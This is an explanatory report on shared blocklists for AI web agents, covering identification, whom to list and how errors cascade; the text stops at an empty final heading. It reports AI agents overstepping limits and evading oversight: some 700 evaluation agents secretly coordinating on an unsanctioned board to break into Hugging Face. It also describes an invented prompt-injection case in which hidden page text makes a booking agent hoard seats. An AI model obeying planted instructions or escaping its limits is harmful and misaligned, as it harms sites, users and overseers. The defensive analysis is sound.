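# Shared blocklists for misbehaving AI agents, and how to keep their errors correctable

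## What is a shared blocklist for AI agents, and does one exist yet?

A shared blocklist is a list of parties for websites to refuse, compiled from several sites' reports and used by other sites that haven't seen the reported conduct themselves. Email providers have used such lists against spammers since the 1990s. The idea now matters for AI agents because they shop, book and log in to accounts on people's behalf, and a number of large sites began turning them away in the autumn of 2026. As far as anyone has reported, each of those sites decided on its own. With a shared list, sites could refuse an agent because of its conduct on another site.

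### The basic terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step towards its task, acts with whatever tools it has and observes the outcome. On the web, its actions might include filling in a form, holding a seat or paying.

The operator is the company or person that runs the agent. It often differs from the developer, which trained the model, and from the user, for whom the agent acts. A site is any website, platform or service that the agent tries to use. For example, when a traveller asks a travel firm's assistant to book a hotel room, the traveller is the user, the travel firm is the operator, the AI company that trained the model is the developer, and the hotel's booking page is the site.

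A site's own block applies only to that site. The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a site tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Its rules cover a single host, so even a subdomain needs its own file. The file is not a security boundary, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. To single out an agent, a site also has to name it in the file. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon wanted to keep out Meta's shopping agent but had no name for it to put in the file, so it relied on its Conditions of Use instead. Sites can enforce such rules technically, for instance by rejecting a login.

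In a shared blocklist, one site, the reporter, sends an accusation to a list keeper. If the list keeper accepts it, they publish a listing that names the accused party and usually gives a reason. Other sites, the subscribers, then refuse that party, perhaps automatically and with no evidence of their own. A party that wants the ban lifted may have to persuade people it has never dealt with.

Sites have other ways to screen visitors. An allowlist names the parties that may enter and excludes everyone else. A reputation score gives each party a number based on its past conduct, and each site sets the lowest number it will accept. If agents carry digital credentials, the issuer can revoke a credential, and sites that check credentials will stop accepting it. Such a credential can be built on Web Bot Auth, a method described in Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* that lets a bot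 prove its identity cryptographically.

### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

Any of these tools can raise an alarm about a party that did nothing wrong (a false positive) or miss a real offender (a false negative). On a shared blocklist, a false positive becomes a false flag, meaning that a party is listed, by mistake or through malice, for something it did not do. A list keeper who accepts weaker evidence will usually catch more offenders but also list more innocent parties.

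The share of listed parties that are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, the share of offenders among everyone checked. As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 agents visit a group of sites in a month and 100 of them misbehave. The sites' detection tool catches 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the well-behaved agents. Since 2% of 9,900 is 198, the list would hold 293 agents, about two-thirds of them innocent. If 2,000 of the 10,000 misbehaved, the same tool would list 1,900 offenders and 160 innocent agents, or roughly one wrong entry in thirteen.

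Nobody can judge a list by the accuracy of its detection tool alone. There are few public figures on how often real agents misbehave, and the refusals of autumn 2026 add little to them.

### Which sites turned agents away in autumn 2026

In the best-known refusal, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's newly unveiled assistant, from shopping on Amazon.com in September, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant entirely, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. The Verge wrote in October that users had also reported that xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the agent of a company named Instinct could not use Amazon, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026).

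The banks were also open about blocking agents. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13 that the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customer accounts. Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits, and the broker Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in for its clients. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said a particular agent might make 30 to 50 login attempts in a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

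Wurster calls these agents "rogue", but an agent that logs in on a client's behalf may be doing exactly what the client asked. One person in the banking industry conceded in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) that a bank cannot call a transaction unauthorized if the customer shared the password. More seriously, Axios reported in October that some agents had attempted actions in bank accounts that seemed independent of their users' instructions. Yet Morgan Stanley blocked third-party agents without having seen a rogue one, according to a person familiar with the matter. Because the banks are blocking a whole class of agents for what they might do, a count of blocked logins is very weak evidence of how often agents misbehave.

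Not all financial firms agree about the risk. Cohen contrasts Schwab with Robinhood, which since May has let customers connect agents that can trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each transaction. Schwab uses something like an allowlist. It admits AI tools through channels it controls, and it limits a version of Anthropic's Claude for financial advisers to read-only access.

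Yelp's refusal is commercial, because it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. Delta's position is less clear. The Verge wrote that the airline was preventing agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, Delta said that it had no integration for booking through third-party agents, but did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any particular tool. A deliberate block is therefore unproven at Delta, and also at Cars.com and Amtrak, where the evidence is that some users' agents stopped working.

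Other refusals were accidents. Parvez's (2026) Engadget article, *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, lists mistaken identity as a cause, alongside security worries and manual blocks. In these cases, a site's defences take the agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Muse ran into "prove you are human" checks at Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners, and Walmart said it had not designed those checks to stop AI assistants. InternetUA reports that Zillow, the property site, acknowledged that its anti-scraping system sometimes blocks agents that Zillow permits, which makes those blocks false positives by the site's own standard.

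Some websites block AI agents by default, regardless of how the agents behave. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers traffic for many websites, announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that it would sort AI traffic into search, agents and model training. Since September 15, websites new to its network have blocked agents and training bots by default on pages with advertising, though owners can change the setting.

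Existing blocks alone are not a sound basis for a shared list. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites. If a list had treated Amazon's block as a report of misconduct, and those retailers had subscribed to it, Muse would have lost access to their sites despite those agreements. A list that took its reports directly from anti-bot software would also collect errors like Zillow's. A usable listing therefore has to record what an agent did, not just that a site blocked it.

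### What AI companies already share

The developers of the largest models do exchange information about threats. They do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the first exchange has run among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what they may send each other:

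- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, with examples that include "potential threat actors" and technical indicators of an attack;
- dangerous capabilities, for example in biological weapons or hacking.

Recipients may use the material only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting threats, researching safety and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that the forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies.

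The exchange moved closer to naming offenders in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In this practice, a competitor sends a company's model large numbers of queries and trains its own model on the answers, in breach of the company's terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports the collaboration, citing people familiar with the matter. To detect copying, a company has to recognise who is sending the queries, or at least how the senders behave.

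Still, shared threat information differs from a shared list of banned parties. A threat report describes a method or a clue, such as the wording of a jailbreak or a suspicious pattern of traffic, and each recipient decides how to respond. A blocklist entry identifies a party that subscribers are meant to refuse. Neither the forum's documents nor the reporting on distillation describes a common register of parties that all members refuse. The companies are also protecting their models from outsiders, whereas a blocklist of agents would protect sites from the agents that run on those models. In practice, a threat report can work as a blocklist if a firm's software automatically rejects every network address in it.

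### No general list has come to light

As of early December 2026, no general, cross-site blocklist of misbehaving AI agents was publicly known, though a few firms could be running one privately.

Existing efforts are partial. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, to share information on threats involving agents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SAFE was a proposal at that point, and it too would cover threat information. Related schemes deal with identity or trust. They include ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording feedback about agents on the Ethereum blockchain; Vouch, a tool for sharing judgements about contributors to open-source software; and China's identity system for agents.

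Website owners also copy lists of AI crawlers from one another. The nonprofit IFTAS publishes the names and network addresses of several, including a tool that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, so that server administrators can block them. These lists identify software by type rather than by misconduct, but they show how copying can spread an error. At least one widely shared list of AI crawlers includes Googlebot, Google's search crawler, according to the network-tools site TrustMyIP (2026). Anyone who pasted that list into robots.txt told Google's search crawler not to visit their site.

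### Why share at all?

The argument for sharing blocklists is that an agent that hoards tickets or tries stolen passwords on one site can move to another within seconds. Without shared information, every site has to suffer the harm before it learns to refuse the agent. Small sites with no security staff suffer most. Operators cannot fix this alone either. Agents on the open internet work with no central governing authority, as Reid and colleagues observe, and the available controls increasingly depend on shared frameworks and collective action.

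A good blocklist could make the web more open to agents, because a site that can recognise known offenders has less reason to shut out every agent. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) argues that sites should stop treating all agents as a threat and should distinguish those willing to follow a site's policies from those that break them.

However, a shared list spreads a mistake to every subscriber at once. When sites decide separately, a user whose agent is wrongly blocked at one shop can usually try another. The harm also extends beyond the agent's operator. Meta's response to the blocks on Muse was that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point holds for any agent running a real errand. Much of the dispute over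 sharing is therefore about whether the people who run a list can find its mistakes and undo them at every subscriber before the operator loses its business.

### The booking agent

In an invented case, a travel firm with six employees runs a booking agent on a large AI company's model. A client asks for a weekend away with two seats at a concert. While comparing hotels, the agent opens a web page where a stranger has hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading the page to reserve every seat it can find for that concert. A language model receives its orders and the text of web pages in the same form and can mistake one for the other. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this weakness prompt injection. The agent follows the hidden instructions and places 340 seat holds on a ticket site in twenty minutes. Each hold is a free reservation that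 lapses after ten minutes unless someone pays. The agent pays for nothing, and while the holds last, real customers find hardly any seats on sale.

The ticket site's staff see the travel firm's agent holding seats faster than any human could, as a ticket tout's software would. They block it and report it to a shared blocklist as a seat hoarder. They are right about the holds but don't know about the hidden text, which was on somebody else's page. The next morning the firm finds the holds in its own logs, stops the agent, bars it from the page with the hidden text and limits it to four holds per client. Neither the firm nor its client wanted the extra seats. No other site has seen the agent misbehave, and nobody has told the firm about the report.

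## Who or what should a listing name?

To report the booking agent, the ticket site must decide whom or what to name. It could name the language model, the version of that model, the run of the agent that held the seats, the key that signed its requests, the travel firm, or the client who requested the trip. The choice determines who loses access when other sites act on the listing, and how easily a real offender can return under another name.

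### The model and its version

A site can rarely tell which model is behind a visit. Web requests carry a label for the software that sent them, but the sender writes that label. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that any attacker could copy an AI system's name into a request. The model usually runs on its vendor's computers, where the site can't see it.

Even if the site knew the model, listing it would block every operator that builds on it. The travel firm rents a model that many other firms also rent, and all of them would lose access over seat holds they had nothing to do with. A determined offender would rent a different model.

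Naming one version is narrower, and it makes some sense when the version itself is at fault, as with a release that keeps retrying despite a site's instructions to stop. But only the developer can repair or withdraw that release, so warning the developer and its customers would probably do more good than a ban.

### The running instance

Chan and colleagues propose identifying a much smaller unit, the instance, which corresponds to one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different orders, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned. Each instance would have an ID made up of a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which might include the name of the company running the system, the system's test results, past incidents, and any other AI systems the instance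 has started.

Before relying on such an ID, a site would need to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Otherwise an attacker could attach a respectable ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and encryption can deal with much of this, but the site would still have to trust the issuer to tell the truth.

Blocking one instance harms almost nobody else but achieves very little. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, regenerating a chatbot's response creates a new instance, so an offender could escape a listing with one click. Instance IDs are more useful as evidence, because an investigator could use one to find the session, check whether someone had hijacked it and work out who was running it. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions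 or contact real people, and would still let instances without IDs use services.

### The key that signs the requests

Web Bot Auth gives sites something they can check for themselves. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* sets out the procedure:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website. It signs the directory as well, so that nobody else can copy the page and register in its name.
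3. It registers the agent and the directory's address with Cloudflare.
4. The agent signs parts of every web request, including at least the domain it is visiting. It also sends the directory's address, a fingerprint of the key and an expiry time.
5. Cloudflare checks the signature against the registered public key. A lifetime of about a minute is often enough, which leaves an eavesdropper little time to reuse a copied request.

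A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the private key. Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents to control, has written that Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but no signature can show that an agent's intentions are good. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) acknowledges that identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour, and introduced continuing checks on whether recognised bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests.

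A block on a key affects everyone whose agent signs with it, which may be many people. When Cloudflare began recognising "signed agents" in August 2025, the first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. According to Lee, in *The age of agents*, the platform signs the requests while its end users direct the agents. If a listing named the platform's key, all its customers could therefore lose access because of one customer's fraud. An operator with its own key can make a new one in seconds, although it would have to register again. The case for listing a key is clearest when the key has been stolen, because the rightful owner can replace it and carry on.

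Agents don't have to sign. *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide last reviewed in August 2026, notes that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI already use the method in production, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has not yet adopted any document for it. Le Hegaret (2026) reports in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* that every major AI platform now embeds a browser that an agent can drive. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns public services and businesses that an agent working through a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. Loosemore advises limiting the action itself, with spending caps and a fresh confirmation before anything serious. Those limits work whether or not the site knows who is acting.

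### How Cloudflare's directory admits and drops agents

A key is of little use to a site that has never heard of its owner. Cloudflare addresses this with BotBase, a directory of the bots and agents it recognises. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for the "Verified" label. The agent must identify itself reliably, through Web Bot Auth, a published list of network addresses, or a lookup that ties its address to a domain name. It must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable, and not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences.

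Operators apply through a form. Until August 28, 2026, applicants had no record of their application's progress and could only email support, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*. A dashboard now shows the status of each application. Copies of Cloudflare's documentation differ on how a rejected operator learns the reason. According to *Signed agents*, the dashboard gives it, while according to *Verified bots*, the operator has to ask support.

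Since July 2026 the directory has also labelled each entry "Direct" or "Intermediary". Only the operator can send requests through a direct bot, while many end users can send them through an intermediary. A list keeper would need the same distinction. If a direct bot misbehaves, its operator is the obvious party to name, but an intermediary's operator may not have known what one customer was doing.

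An operator can lose its place in the directory because its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, because it added network addresses that it shares with others, or because an attacker took over its addresses. In the last case the operator is the victim of a crime, so a shared blocklist shouldn't treat removal from the directory as a report of misconduct.

Cloudflare has also used removal as a punishment. In 2025 it de-listed the AI search company Perplexity and added rules to help customers block the company's hidden crawlers. Cloudflare's researchers had run tests on hidden domains and concluded that the crawlers kept changing their names and network addresses to get past robots.txt blocks. Perplexity denied any unauthorised scraping, according to Particle.news' *Cloudflare De-Lists Perplexity Bots After Unmasking Stealth Crawling*. Cloudflare itself gathered the evidence, judged it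 and supplied the rules for enforcing its decision across its network.

Cloudflare also stands to earn from both websites and agents. It sells bot management to websites, and in August it announced wallets that will handle agents' payments and give them a verifiable identity (Cloudflare, 2026). Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, calls request signing the right building block but objects to Cloudflare acting as arbiter, because new or niche agents start at a disadvantage when the trusted signal comes from one company's registry. The worry is reasonable for small operators. A 2024 copy of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, which a six-person travel firm might never reach.

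Cloudflare partly addressed this criticism in October 2025 when it proposed an open format for registries of signing agents, described in PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. Other bodies could use the format to keep their own lists, and Vercel, Shopify and Visa have already implemented the signing method.

### The operator

The operator is usually the most useful party to name, because it can stop the agent, change its limits, pay for damage and reply when contacted. Cloudflare's *Building a better internet with responsible AI bot principles* asks companies to publicly name the legal entity responsible for each AI bot and give a point of contact. A list keeper needs the same details to notify the operator of an accusation.

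Changing a company's name is also more trouble than changing a key, though still quite possible. But naming a company can affect many bystanders. Naming the travel firm affects six employees and their clients, while naming OpenAI would affect everyone who uses its agents. A listing can reduce the damage by naming only one deployment, meaning a single agent or service that the operator runs.

### The user and the Hashed User ID

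Sometimes a user misbehaves through an agent whose operator has done nothing wrong. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper published on November 5, deals with this problem. When an agent runs on a remote computer, the site can see the agent but cannot see the person behind it. The paper's central rule, as Rijo summarises it in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), is that users and sites should keep their business relationship and security duties even when an intermediary comes between them.

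Cloudflare argues that sites can't simply refuse intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents, but it doesn't give agents' current share of traffic or say when it expects them to become the majority. It also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, but didn't name the members.

Cloudflare's existing tool for singling out one user is the Hashed User ID. When someone logs in to a participating site, Cloudflare converts the contents of the username field into a code using a cryptographic hash, which is impractical to reverse. The same username on the same site always produces the same code, and Cloudflare does not store the username, according to Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*. The site can then see what the account has been doing and block it, while other customers of the same agent keep shopping. Cloudflare added a dashboard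 for such investigations in October, according to its *Follow the thread* (2026).

The tool has gaps. It can't tell apart users who aren't logged in, and Cloudflare launched it for enterprise customers. A banned user can also open another account. Lee notes that disposable email services let attackers create thousands of accounts, which is why the same product checks for throwaway addresses.

For a shared list, the bigger limitation is that each code works on only one domain. If the ticket site reported a Hashed User ID, a hotel site could not match it to anyone. This makes the codes useless for cross-site blocking, but it also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. An agent's tasks may reveal a medical condition,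 or a job search that the user is hiding from an employer. A shared blocklist of users would need the kind of common identifier Flanagan worries about, unless anonymous credentials could replace it. Without such credentials, bans on users are better left to individual sites.

### Tracing an unsigned agent to its owner

Signatures don't help with agents that don't sign, and these may include the worst offenders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace them by connecting what a site sees to the logs of the company that hosts the model, which the paper calls the vendor. The site can see what the agent did but not the account behind it. The vendor has logs of every call and the account responsible, but can't see what the agent did on other people's websites.

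A site that has suffered harm goes to an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The body plants distinctive signals called canaries in material that the agent is likely to read. When the agent passes the material to its model, the canaries enter the vendor's logs. The body then gives the vendor the canaries and a narrow time window, and the vendor looks for sessions in that window containing enough of the canaries. A match identifies an account, which the vendor can investigate, warn or suspend.

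The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference number. An operator trying to hide could filter out strange strings or paraphrase everything before the model sees it. To counter this, the researchers use canaries based on meaning rather than exact words, such as an unusual combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. The agent needs that information for its task, so removing it should make the agent perform worse.

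Chocron and colleagues tested web, communication and hacking agents. They report near-perfect detection with simple strings when the operator wasn't hiding, and robust results with the subtler kind when the operator was. The detection rate measures how often the search finds the right session, but a list keeper would care at least as much about how often it returns the wrong one. A vendor searches a great many sessions, and a chance match could put an innocent firm on the list. Picking several canaries in secret and searching only a short period both reduce that risk.

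The method works only for agents that use a model on a vendor's servers, so it cannot trace an operator that runs a model on its own machines. The vendor must also keep logs and search them honestly, and someone must show the agent the canary while it is still active. That is hard when an incident lasts twenty minutes, unless the site routinely prints a unique reference on each reservation. In the booking agent's case, even a perfect trace would lead to the travel firm without showing that a stranger's web page had set off the holds.

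### Hidden instructions, new models and hired agents

The stranger who wrote the hidden instructions is the guilty party in the booking agent's case, but the ticket site can't name someone it doesn't know about. The travel firm is partly to blame because it let its agent hold far more seats than any client could need. Chocron and colleagues class this sort of incident as unintentional harm but leave open whether the operator is responsible for it.

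The fairest listing would name the firm's booking agent and describe only the unpaid holds that the site saw. It should not call the firm a seat hoarder, because that is a guess about motive. It should also be removed once the firm shows that it has fixed the problem.

If an operator replaces a faulty model with a better one but keeps the same name and key, the old listing describes an agent that in practice no longer exists. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn of the reverse, that someone could build up a good reputation and then secretly switch to a malicious model. They propose an identity with four separate parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a link to the human who delegated the task. A mismatch between the model's fingerprint and its behaviour would expose the switch.

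Separating the parts as they do is useful even if nobody builds the full system. An ordinary website can't inspect the model behind a request, and an operator that rents a model may not be able to fingerprint it either. A listing could still record the date of the conduct and, if the operator discloses it, the model version. A new model should prompt a review but not automatic removal, since otherwise any offender could clear its record by changing models.

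Sub-agents make it harder to see who ordered an action. A travel assistant might hire another company's ticket-buying agent, which then starts several helpers of its own. The ticket site deals only with the last agent in the chain. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each instance's ID to the one that created it, so that an investigator can follow the chain back. Cloudflare is experimenting with a request header that carries an operator's identity through intermediaries it trusts. But as Flanagan points out, not everyone in a transaction needs to know everything about it, and a full chain could expose the user. A list should start with the operator whose agent accessed the site, and name parties further up the chain only if there is evidence of who ordered the misconduct.

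### Whom a list would have named after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

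Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. According to Chocron and colleagues, OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in its evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Until then, a shared list could have named only technical traces, such as accounts and network addresses, which other people might also have been using.

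Once OpenAI's role was known, a list keeper would have had several poor options. It could have listed the 700 instances, but those names would have been useless as soon as the evaluation ended. Listing the model would have punished other people running it under quite different conditions. There was no outside user to list, because OpenAI had set the task itself.

That leaves OpenAI, which was both developer and operator. It was the right party to hold responsible, and California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported. But a listing that named only "OpenAI" could have led sites to refuse ChatGPT agent, whose users had no part in the attack. A better entry would have named OpenAI's evaluation system but not its consumer products. Operators can make that easier by using a separate signing key for each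 deployment. But agents that have escaped their limits can't be relied on to sign anything, so the list then depends on the operator coming forward.

### Matching the name to the misconduct

For most misconduct, a shared listing should name the operator and the particular deployment. It should use the key to recognise the agent and keep any instance ID as evidence. Some cases call for a different name:

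| What happened | Whom or what to name |
|---|---|
| One user directs a shared agent to commit fraud | The user's account, on the affected site only |
| An operator runs an abusive agent, or ignores repeated reports about its users | The operator, across its deployments if the abuse extends to them |
| Careless settings or hidden instructions cause harm | The one deployment, until the operator fixes it |
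| A model version misbehaves for many operators | The version, in a warning to its developer and operators |
| Someone steals a signing key | The key alone |
| Nobody can tell who runs the agent | No party, only short-lived technical clues |

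## How does one wrong report turn into many refusals?

Suppose the list keeper accepts the ticket site's report and lists the travel firm's booking agent. A hotel site that subscribes to the list has never dealt with the agent, so refusing it may be a sensible precaution. The problem arises when many sites make the same decision. The numbers of agents and sites below are hypothetical and illustrate the arithmetic.

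### What one flag is worth

When offenders are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly innocent agents. Suppose that 0.5% of a million agents misbehave, and that a detector catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of the 14,700 agents it flags, only 4,750 (about 32%) are offenders.

Before any flag, the odds that an agent is an offender are 1 to 199. The detector flags 95% of guilty agents and 1% of innocent ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 95. The new odds are 95 to 199, which is again a 32% chance of guilt. The flag is still strong evidence, since it raises that chance from 0.5% to 32%.

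### One flag, twenty refusals

Now suppose that 20 sites are more careful. Each wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent agents, and their mistakes are independent. If 1,000 innocent agents each visit all 20 sites and the sites decide separately, they will make 20 wrongful refusals on average. Nearly every agent affected will be refused by only one site and can still use the other 19.

Then the sites set up a shared list, so that a flag from any one site blocks the agent at all 20. The chance that at least one site flags a given innocent agent is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98%, so about 20 of the thousand agents are wrongly flagged, as before. But all 20 sites now refuse each of those agents, and the number of wrongful refusals rises from 20 to 396.

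Each site now wrongly refuses almost 2% of innocent agents, up from 0.1%, because it repeats the other sites' mistakes as well as making its own. A site that checks only its own detector will not notice the problem, because the detector is no worse than before. With 200 reporting sites, the same rule would shut out 18% of innocent agents everywhere.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose the detector from the first example flags an agent, a second list imports the entry, and a security company's data feed imports it from the second list. The hotel site checks all three sources and finds the agent on each. The second and third entries are copies that add no evidence, so the chance of guilt is still 32%. But if the site treats the entries as three independent findings, it multiplies the odds of guilt by 95 three times and gets roughly 4,300 to 1, a 99.98% chance.

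The mistake is easy to make because the multiplication would be correct if three detectors had reached the same conclusion independently. Detectors are independent if, when one wrongly flags an innocent agent, the next is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

Many cases fall in between. Suppose two sites use anti-bot software from the same vendor, and the second site flags 95% of the offenders that the first flagged, but also half of the innocent agents that the first wrongly flagged. The second site's flag then multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.9 (95% divided by 50%). This raises the chance of guilt from 32% to 48%, whereas an independent second flag would have raised it to 98%.

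Sites that use language models to judge agents' conduct may make the same mistakes even if they buy from different vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer and for models that were individually more accurate. Better detectors would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to spot by comparing detectors.

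### When a site ignores its own good experience

Two papers from 1992 show why a site that has had good experiences with an agent might still trust the list over them, even if the site reasons correctly.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants. General opinion favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, so she falls back on general opinion and also picks A. She would have picked A whichever restaurant her tip favoured, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, so all 100 end up at A.

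Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade and calculate how often it goes wrong. To apply their model to websites, assume that an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each site's own dealings with it give the right impression 70% of the time. Sites decide one after another. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. A cascade of refusals could then start like this:

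1. The first site has a bad experience and refuses the agent.
2. The second has a good experience, which exactly offsets the first site's refusal. It tosses a coin and refuses.
3. The third also has a good experience, but it sees two refusals. The first must reflect a bad experience, and the second probably does. Even after counting its own good experience, the site puts the chance that the agent is bad at 57%, so it refuses.
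4. The fourth site realises that the third would have refused in any case, so it learns nothing from that refusal. It faces the same evidence as the third site did and refuses too, as does every site after it.

One site's bad experience can be enough to start a cascade of refusals. If p is the chance that a site's own impression is right, the chance that a good agent ends up in such a cascade is (2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. At p = 0.7 that is 24.7%, so the cascade is right about 75% of the time, barely better than the 70% for a site acting alone. If 21 sites pooled their impressions and followed the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

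The model unrealistically assumes that half of all agents are bad, but the same result can occur when offenders are rare. Admitting a fraudster usually harms a site more than turning away an honest customer's agent. If 0.5% of agents are offenders, and a site considers admitting one 199 times as bad as refusing an innocent agent, it will make the same decisions as in the model. A quarter of innocent agents would again end up shut out everywhere. Sites that worried less about fraud would need more evidence before refusing an agent.

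A respected first mover makes the problem worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), points out that if everyone knows the first decision-maker is even slightly better informed, everyone else immediately copies its decision. In the example, if a large retailer went first and was known to be right slightly more than 70% of the time, everyone would end up with its error rate of nearly 30%. Some courts guard against this by having junior judges vote first. Banerjee similarly suggests preventing the first few people from seeing one another's choices.

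People treat other people's refusals as evidence. The survey cites research in which patients turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and field experiments in which employers took a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant.

In theory, cascades are fragile. Sites in the model know that the earlier refusals rest on very little evidence, so one new public fact, such as a retraction by the ticket site, can change everyone's behaviour. Real subscribers may not respond so readily. A site that blocks automatically never reconsiders, and one that mistakes 50 refusals for 50 separate findings will need a lot of evidence before it stops blocking the agent.

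### AI models that follow the crowd

Sites might let an AI model decide which agents to admit, and the model could follow the crowd more readily than a person would. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on a task adapted from a well-known experiment with human listeners. Simulated listeners took turns: each chose four of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some could see how many recommendations each song already had.

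Seeing the counts changed every model's recommendations. For all 13 models, when the songs were sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 simulated listeners predicted later success better than the songs' own appeal did. In the human experiment, popularity moved back towards appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the language models showed no such consistent correction.

More capable models herded less, so newer models may do better on a task this simple. But groups that herded less did not always correct themselves. Recommending songs also differs greatly from judging fraud, and the human listeners had different songs and a somewhat different task. The result is a reason to test an AI gatekeeper with and without access to other sites' decisions before relying on it.

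### Why a wrong block lasts

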